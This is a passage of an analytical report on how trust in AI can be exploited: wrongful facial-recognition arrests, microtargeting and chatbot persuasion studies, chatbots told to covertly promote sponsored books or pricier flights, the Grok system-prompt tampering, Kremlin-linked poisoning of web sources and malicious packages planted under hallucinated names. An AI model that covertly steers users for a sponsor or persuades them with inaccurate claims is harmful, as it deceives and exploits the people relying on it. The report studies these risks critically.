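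The inspector general found no bias in the software, which looks for objects and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

### How a face search finds the wrong person

In February 2025, a woman told New York police that a delivery man about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds had exposed himself to her. In April, police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier, and held him for two days (Cranmore, 2025, *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*).

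Police had run poor-quality footage through facial recognition software, which compares a face with stored photographs and returns the closest matches. It returned six men, according to Futurism's summary of a New York Times investigation. An investigator noted that a match made someone only a possible suspect and did not justify an arrest. Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others. The woman picked him confidently, which gave them grounds to arrest him.

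A very accurate system can still produce wrong matches when it searches a large database. Suppose that police hold a million photographs, and that each innocent person's photograph has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of matching the man in the footage as closely as the culprit's would. The search will find five innocent lookalikes on average. With ten million photographs, it will find 50, and the closest will probably look even more like him. The resemblance may be convincing, but a search of so many faces would be expected to produce one.

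If a search of a million photographs returns six equally similar faces, and there is an even chance that the culprit is one of them, each man has a 1 in 12 chance of being guilty. That is a valuable lead, because detectives who checked where all six had been would have an even chance of finding the culprit.

The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who cannot afford lawyers, says that the department's specialist facial identification unit had already searched its photographs and found no match for the man. Hours later, a unit of the intelligence division matched him to Williams. The first result should have lowered confidence in the second. Suppose there was an even chance that police held the culprit's photograph, and that the first search would have found it four times in five if they did. After that search failed, the chance that they held it would be 1 in 6. If the second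 unit searched the same photographs and returned six faces, each man's chance of being guilty would be about 1 in 36.

### Why the line-up adds so little

A line-up tests a suspicion well only if an innocent suspect is unlikely to be picked. Face searches make such a pick more likely, because they select people who look like the culprit. As with the military approver's decision, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of the chance that the witness picks a guilty suspect to the chance that they pick an innocent one.

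In the following example, the witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. The witness picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do, but 50% of the time if the suspect is a lookalike.

| | Suspect no more similar than the others | Suspect chosen by a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being picked if guilty | 60% | 60% |
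| Chance of being picked if innocent | 10% | 50% |
| Factor by which a pick raises the odds | 6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of guilt before the line-up | 8% | 8% |
| Chance of guilt after being picked | 35% | 10% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a witness's confidence can mislead. The software and the witness are responding to the same resemblance, so their agreement is weak evidence. Evidence unrelated to the man's face would be much more useful. Atlanta Black Star (2025) reported that police in Williams's case had the woman's description and his statement that he had been driving home from his job in Connecticut. An eight-inch difference in height should have counted for more than her choice from the photographs.

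Other police forces have disregarded evidence against a match. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, for a carjacking by someone who was not visibly pregnant, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 after a face match and a line-up, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU, which represents Dillon, says that police obtained a warrant without telling the court two important facts, so the judge could not consider them. A restaurant employee had called the culprit a regular customer, although Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby.

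### Is it enough to call a match a lead?

Many police forces forbid arrests based on a face recognition match alone. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who allegedly arrested him for cheque fraud based solely on a match. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. Such a rule gives little protection if police can satisfy it by putting the matched person in a line-up.

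A face match led to six months in jail for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whose bank records placed her in her home state at the time of the crime. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, initially denied wrongdoing. The police chief admitted errors in the investigation in March 2026, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026). Lipps sued in September, and the city has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, according to *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (Electric 94.9, 2026).

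The ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by June 2026. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to the right person. The count is probably too low, because police do not always disclose that they used the software. ACLU of Georgia describes a woman who spent six months in jail after Maryland police concealed from the court that they had relied on a match.

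Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. British police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 after a facial recognition error linked him to a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings elsewhere. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that police had his photograph only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and that they have now taken a second photograph. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* cites a British government laboratory's finding that, in some circumstances, the algorithm wrongly matches Black and Asian people more often than white people.

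The benefits are harder to document. HMICS, the Scottish police inspectorate, argues that facial recognition with suitable safeguards could reduce the threat from violent and sexual offenders, but this is an expectation rather than a measured result. In Baltimore County, councilman Julian Jones said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. The joint statement from the schools and police describes none of these cases, so outsiders can't judge what would have happened without the system.

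### Missed weapons and dismissed alerts

Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that Omnilert also missed a real gun in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. Lowering the alert threshold might catch more guns, but it would also produce more false alarms like the one at Kenwood. Staff can over-rely on such a system by assuming that nobody is armed when it raises no alert.

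Security staff can also reject correct alerts. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) studied this in a simulation of cybersecurity analysts' work, which involves sorting through many possible attacks under time pressure. An AI tool recommended a severity rating for each alert. Some alerts were clearly harmless, some clearly malicious, and others ambiguous or misleading.

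Participants who saw the tool succeed early often came to accept its recommendations almost automatically. They decided faster and described their choices as "obvious". Those who noticed early errors tended to keep checking its advice and often overrode it, even after the tool had improved. A serious failure was more likely to change people's habits than a gradual improvement was. Confident wording made people, including some sceptics, more likely to accept a recommendation. Sceptics took cautious wording as confirmation of their doubts.

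These results are suggestive at best. Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part or how large the effects were, and not all the participants were professional analysts. They say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, the tool's early record can't by itself explain why some people came to rely on it and others to resist it. Perhaps some noticed early errors that others missed, or began with different expectations. Malamas and Koutras think that a heavy workload helps entrench these habits, which is plausible given what alarm fatigue does in hospitals, but they do not describe comparing busier participants with less busy ones.

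They regard both habits, extra checking and overriding the tool, as rational ways of coping with uncertainty and strain. That is easier to accept for extra checking, which takes time but can reveal that the tool has improved. An analyst who overrides a correct alert may leave an intruder in the network and not find out until the damage is done.

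## Can trust in an AI system be used to change what people think, do and buy?

The owner of an AI system, or an advertiser who pays the owner, can gain by steering the people who trust it. In Minab, Birmingham and Baltimore County, by contrast, nobody set out to mislead the people who relied on faulty AI output. Years before ChatGPT, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica offered American campaigns a way to influence voters with Facebook data.

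### What Cambridge Analytica took and what it claimed

Research had suggested that the pages a person "likes" on Facebook can predict traits such as extraversion. To exploit this, Cambridge Analytica worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge University whose Facebook app could give users a personality quiz. In 2019 the FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the company and Kogan had used the app to get people's data by deception. Users received a small fee for answering questions, but almost half at first refused to share their profile information. The app displayed an assurance that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it collected the IDs that lead to their profiles.

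Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app. Facebook also let it collect data about their friends, which added 50 to 65 million people who had never used it. About 30 million of these users and friends were identifiable Americans, and Cambridge Analytica matched their predicted personalities to voter records. The FTC later ruled that the company's conduct had been deceptive.

The company claimed in its marketing material to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined the company's servers and thought this was probably an exaggeration. It published a partial list of the company's data from September 2015. A person who appeared in every dataset with a stated size would have had about 4,100 data points, and the largest of those datasets covered 160 million people. Most of the data was ordinary commercial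 information. Only ten points per person, for 30 million people, came from personality inventories.

The ICO found that the company mainly used standard, freely available software. The company's predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build the models, and some of its own staff doubted them. The ICO could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. It concluded that the data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because what Kogan shared with the company was about American voters. The two regulators' findings are evidence of deception and careless handling of data, but neither measured whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

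### How much does targeting add?

Psychological targeting means predicting people's personalities from their data and tailoring advertisements to those predictions. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes a field experiment by Matz and colleagues, involving over 3.5 million people, in which advertisements tailored to predicted personality were more persuasive and affected what people bought.

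The size of the benefit depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a campaign has two advertisements and two equally large groups of voters. The table shows how far each advertisement moves each group on a 100-point scale.

| | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the jobs advertisement | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone sees the safety advertisement | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Each group sees the one that suits it | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
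| Each group sees the one that doesn't | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Targeted advertisements beat mismatched ones by 4 points. But personal data adds only 1.5 points, because a campaign without it would show everyone the jobs advertisement. If the same advertisement worked best for both groups, the data would add nothing.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues made the stricter comparison in a 2023 paper, *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. According to MIT News, they first tested many video advertisements on over 23,000 people. They then showed more than 5,000 others the best advertisement overall, a random one, or one that a model had chosen for them using up to four personal characteristics. Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than the best single advertisement, but adding more characteristics brought no further gain.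 The benefit varied considerably between the two policies tested, and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

A language model can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from prewritten ones. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this with GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) and found that messages tailored to readers' politics and demographics were, on average, no more persuasive than the best untargeted message.

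Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky are more worried. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), they found small but consistent gains from matching political advertisements to people's personalities. They estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people per 100,000, enough to matter in a close election. That figure compares well-matched advertisements with moderately mismatched ones, so it may overstate what a campaign would gain over its best general advertisement. It also counts people who rated an advertisement as persuasive, some of whom may not have changed their minds.

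### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can answer objections as well as deliver a message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

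The table compares several ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, differing only in its later training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
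| Giving the model data about the person | 0.4 |

Picking among draft replies requires a second model that predicts which one will change someone's mind most. This method made a language model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the consent of a large AI company.

Every chatbot in the experiment could respond to what the person had just written, so the 0.4 points measure only the added value of having data about the person beforehand, not the value of adapting during the conversation. Someone who explains their doubts to a chatbot gives it much of what a persuader would want to know.

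The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, and many were false. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

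The false claims seem to be a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims, which few users have time to check, may be what persuades people. This would also help explain why GPT-5, with messages four times as long, beat human advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI could defeat even elite debaters, including four world champions, though only in typed conversation.

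In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that AI messages shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but they found no evidence that customised or interactive messages worked better than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, who did find that conversation helped, had a far larger sample, but the difference in results suggests that the advantage of conversation depends on how the chatbot uses it.

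### Tailoring and warmth can backfire

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested personalisation on a subject nobody had an opinion about. Their 407 British participants read about an invented city at risk of flooding and a budget experts recommended to cover the risks of a new barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some related them to the participant's work, studies or hobbies, some added praise and emojis, and some did both.

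The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. An assistant with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that may be due to chance. The tailoring was heavy-handed. The assistant announced that it would explain things "based on your background in" the person's field, which participants may have seen as an attempt to win them over.

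None of this detectably changed decisions. With each version of the assistant, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. Their design can't establish that, because the assistant always spoke last and the experts had no chance to reply. The study also had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant.

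### Changing minds and prompting action

Persuaders often want people to act, which may take a different kind of conversation from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, except in the control group, which talked to an AI about something non-political. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address.

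Persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave an average of eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the true relationship could still be fairly strong, whether positive or negative. Comparing particular methods is more informative. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the methods, such as asking people to plan when they would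 act or to imagine regretting inaction, added 23.7 points.

This may be because the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while extra signatures came mainly from those who did. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to get its supporters to act without changing anyone's mind, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this. However, the actions took little effort, and the participants were paid to have the conversation. Persuading someone to change a medical treatment or spend a weekend canvassing could be much harder.

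### Eight weeks with a stealthily persuasive assistant

In all these experiments, the persuasive conversation was part of the task. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before any persuasion began, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

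The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the assistant argued against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, when there was a natural opening, at most once per session. A second AI model removed closing paragraphs in which the argument seemed forced. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks. The researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

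Basic income should have been a relatively easy topic for stealth persuasion, because few people have firm opinions on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. Yet after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60%. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

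| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median words about basic income in a persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in the impression that it was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

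If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to above 51.4% of it. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move them above 64%.

The weakness of the message accounts for more of the gap than the rarity of openings, which Velez and colleagues emphasise. The stealth instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had shifted as much as people did after the overt conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). The actual shift was less than a fifth of that. People with more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as people with few, but they were no more persuaded.

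Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, and that effect would fade. If 40% of it remained after a month, as in the British experiments, it would be about 0.14, which is four times the stealth effect rather than ten. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was also 0.14, though this group may have differed from the rest in other ways.

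A separate test suggests that subtle instructions can work when the user is already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. An assistant instructed to present social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

People in the stealth persuasion group found the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it. They trusted it as much as other participants did and used it about as often, but they may have stayed because they were paid to use it.

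### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies. Their evidence supports this for the threat they simulated, in which a company quietly tells its chatbot to promote one policy, but it is weaker for other ways of using a chatbot to influence people.

They studied a single issue and expect even smaller effects on subjects where people's views are more fixed. But a company could favour one party across many subjects, which would give it more chances to influence people. Outside auditors would also find this bias more easily, since it would appear in answers to many different questions.

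The payments probably made persuasion easier, because participants had more conversations than they otherwise might have. But participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them wary. The assistant was also milder than it could have been, because the researchers changed only its instructions and did not train it to persuade. Special training raised persuasiveness by at most 51% in the British experiments, and the same increase would raise the stealth effect only to about 0.05. A company could gain more by having its assistant argue at greater length, but this would increase the risk of exposure.

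A small effect can still matter across millions of people. Suppose that 10 million people vote in a referendum, that 3 million of them use the same assistant, and that it moves one in a hundred of those users from "no" to "yes". That shifts 30,000 votes and changes the margin by 60,000, or 0.6% of the total, which is enough to decide only a very close vote. The estimate of one in a hundred is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with no effect or with nearly four in a hundred.

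The share of people who discuss elections with a chatbot can be much larger than the share of conversations about elections. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. If these subjects came up at random, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a 40% chance of discussing elections at least once in the ten weeks before an election, and a 1% chance of asking how to vote. The true shares of users are probably lower, because a few people will account for many of these conversations. But the survey experiments may be a good guide to how a chatbot could influence those who do ask how to vote, because they have started the kind of conversation in which chatbots are most persuasive.

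### When the user asks what to buy

People ask AI assistants for shopping advice much more often than for voting advice. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 concerned recommendations for products or services. That is about 200 times the share of Claude conversations that asked for a voting recommendation. Shoppers have also asked the assistant to express a preference, so a recommendation doesn't make them suspicious, and they may buy the product within minutes.

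In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

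| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

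If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The openly promotional chatbot therefore steered about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen another book to a sponsored one. Putting sponsored books first had little effect, so the persuasion came from what the chatbot wrote about them.

The last column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Most people scored zero because they noticed no bias. Only 22% of those who talked to the promotional chatbot and 15% of those who talked to the secretive one reported any. People who did notice bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

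Labels lowered the share of participants choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points. This difference may be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a reduction of about 12 points. Hiding the promotion lowered the share much more, by about 20 points. As in the experiment on basic income, the chatbot was less persuasive when it had to be discreet, but here it still nearly doubled the sponsored books' share.

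The experiment shows how far a chatbot can steer people, but it did not test how much this harms them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about as many kept it after talking to a promotional chatbot as after using search. When they learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. In a real market, however, the sellers who pay most for promotion may be those with the highest prices or the largest profit margins.

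Chatbots will promote poorer deals if their operators ask them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction to favour it. The paper also tested 12 models to see whether requests added to a user's prompt could prevent this. The most effective request cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 for ten open models and eliminated them for two from OpenAI, but users who do not suspect the assistant have no reason to add it.

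### How chatbot advertising works now

Google extended advertising to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By late August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, that the advertising service was available in 89 countries, and that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week.

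Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that a language model works out what the user wants from the whole conversation, and an auction then decides which advertisement appears. Cambridge Analytica had to guess people's interests from pages they had liked, whereas a person planning a renovation may tell ChatGPT their budget, their deadline and the worry holding them back. Advertisers can also find out whether an advertisement led to a sale and improve the next one, but a political campaign rarely learns how anyone voted. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools for measuring such results.

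ChatGPT's advertisements appear below the chat, labelled "sponsored", and Plus and Pro subscribers don't see them, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says the advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, the arrangement most resembles the bookshop chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. That chatbot had little effect on what people chose. The strong effects came from chatbots that argued for the sponsor's product, and nothing in these sources suggests that ChatGPT's own answers do this.

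OpenAI has begun to test something closer to the bookshop experiment. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026, which let a person who clicks on an advertisement talk to an agent sponsored by the business. The user is more likely to recognise a sales pitch than in the experiment, because they have clicked on an advertisement and the agent represents a particular business. But most people who saw warnings and labels in the experiment still chose a sponsored book. People who trust ChatGPT's ordinary answers may also extend that trust to a seller's agent they reach through the same app.

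Users can't easily check whether advertising affects an assistant's ordinary answers. Assistants may recommend different products when someone repeats the same question, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, so one surprising recommendation is poor evidence of bias. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand 20% of the time and a hidden deal raises this to 30%. A customer who asked twice couldn't detect the change. An auditor would need to ask about 300 times before the change and 300 times after it to have a good chance of detecting it.

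## How can trust in a few widely used systems be exploited on a large scale?

Systemic exploitation is possible because one change to a widely used system, or one falsehood it picks up, can affect everyone who relies on it. For example, if a hidden deal raises an assistant's recommendations of one brand from 20% to 30%, a single shopper will hardly notice, but if a million people ask, the assistant will recommend that brand to 100,000 more of them.

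### Why shared errors are worse than scattered ones

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different adviser the same question, and each adviser has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 50 people will get a wrong answer, almost always between 30 and 70, and they can discover the mistake by talking to the others. If all 1,000 people instead ask one adviser that gives everyone the same answer, a wrong answer will reach all of them or none of them.

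| | 1,000 independent advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on average | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of more than 100 wrong answers | Practically zero | 5% |
| Advisers an attacker must corrupt to reach everyone | 1,000 | 1 |

The shared adviser is also a more profitable target. If corrupting any adviser costs $1,000 and each deceived client is worth $10, attacking an independent adviser loses $990, while attacking the shared one makes $9,000.

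Researchers call this kind of dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off than noisier but independent evaluators would. Similarly, it is sensible for each person to pick the most accurate chatbot, but if everyone picks the same one, everyone becomes more exposed.

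Asking the same model several times adds little. If *N* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

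But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the estimated monoculture can virtually disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. Random choice is a poor baseline if one wrong option is more tempting than the others. If 70% of people who get a question wrong choose that option and 15% choose each of the other two, two strangers who are both wrong will choose the same option 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 54% of the time. The 60% agreement is therefore weak evidence that the models have a common flaw.

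When chatbots make the same errors, for whatever reason, a second chatbot is a less reliable check on the first. Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over those options, an answer they agree on is wrong about once in 244 cases. If half of each chatbot's errors fall on questions the other also gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those questions, an answer they agree on is wrong about once in 29 cases.

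### Changing a system's instructions

The owner of a chatbot gives it written instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

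Grok's owner, xAI, said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company admitting that someone had circumvented its review process. xAI promised extra checks on employees, round-the-clock monitoring and public system prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both explanations are true, people inside the company bypassed its controls twice in about three months.

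Users noticed the May change because Grok brought up South Africa where it was irrelevant. An instruction that took effect only when someone asked about South Africa would have reached fewer people but might have lasted much longer. Publishing the prompts makes such an instruction easier to find, as long as the published prompts are the ones in use, but it can't reveal a bias that a company has trained into the model.

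Owners can also harm many users unintentionally. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed one of the chatbot's instructions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, said changes to Grok seemed to have made it more likely to reproduce toxic content from its training data.

### Planting material for assistants to repeat

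Outsiders can influence an assistant without access to its instructions, because it learns from public text and often searches the web. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes a March 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, in which leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives a third of the time.

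In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims and found much less repetition. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to "data voids", topics with little reliable information online, rather than to deliberate manipulation of the chatbots.

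The two tests used different questions, so neither gives a general rate. NewsGuard's result doesn't show that the network caused the errors. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the Pravda sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A chatbot could therefore have found the same claim elsewhere.

A more recent test was fairly reassuring. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left a story completely unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed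 more often than the links did.

Deliberate planting may work best where a data void already exists. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT had cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon when asked about a close congressional race in Michigan. The Beacon looked like a local newspaper, but all 16 of its stories were about one candidate. It belonged to a group of 37 sites, all but one of which were registered within eight minutes.

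ChatGPT cited the group in 19 of 37 answers. It cited the same site every time for five city-council candidates, who probably had little other coverage. Huo could not find out who ran the sites, and the one promoted candidate who responded denied being behind them. Most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records, so much of what they published may have been accurate, but readers could still mistake a campaign's message for independent reporting.

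Fraudsters can exploit the same weakness by planting a false customer-service number. Few pages may list the real number for a small company's refund desk, so a false one has little competition. A caller who trusts it will expect to be asked for payment details, and may not realise anything is wrong until the money has gone.

### Waiting for a predictable mistake

Attackers can also exploit mistakes that a model makes on its own. Programmers build software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they download by name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker publishes malicious code under one of these names, people who follow the recommendation will install it.

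Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models that write code. About 5% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with about 22% for open models. An attacker can use an invented name only if models keep inventing it. The researchers took prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times, and 43% of those names came back every time.

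A rare error can therefore be worth exploiting. If a model invents a particular package name in one answer out of 10,000 and gives 10 million answers about code, 1,000 people will see that name. The models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably invent fewer packages. But if the error becomes ten times rarer while use grows tenfold, just as many people will see it.

The attack also defeats the most obvious check, which is to search for the package. Before the attacker creates it, a programmer who searches will find nothing and realise that the model was wrong. Afterwards, the search will find the attacker's package and seem to confirm the recommendation.

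### Voters who ask AI about elections

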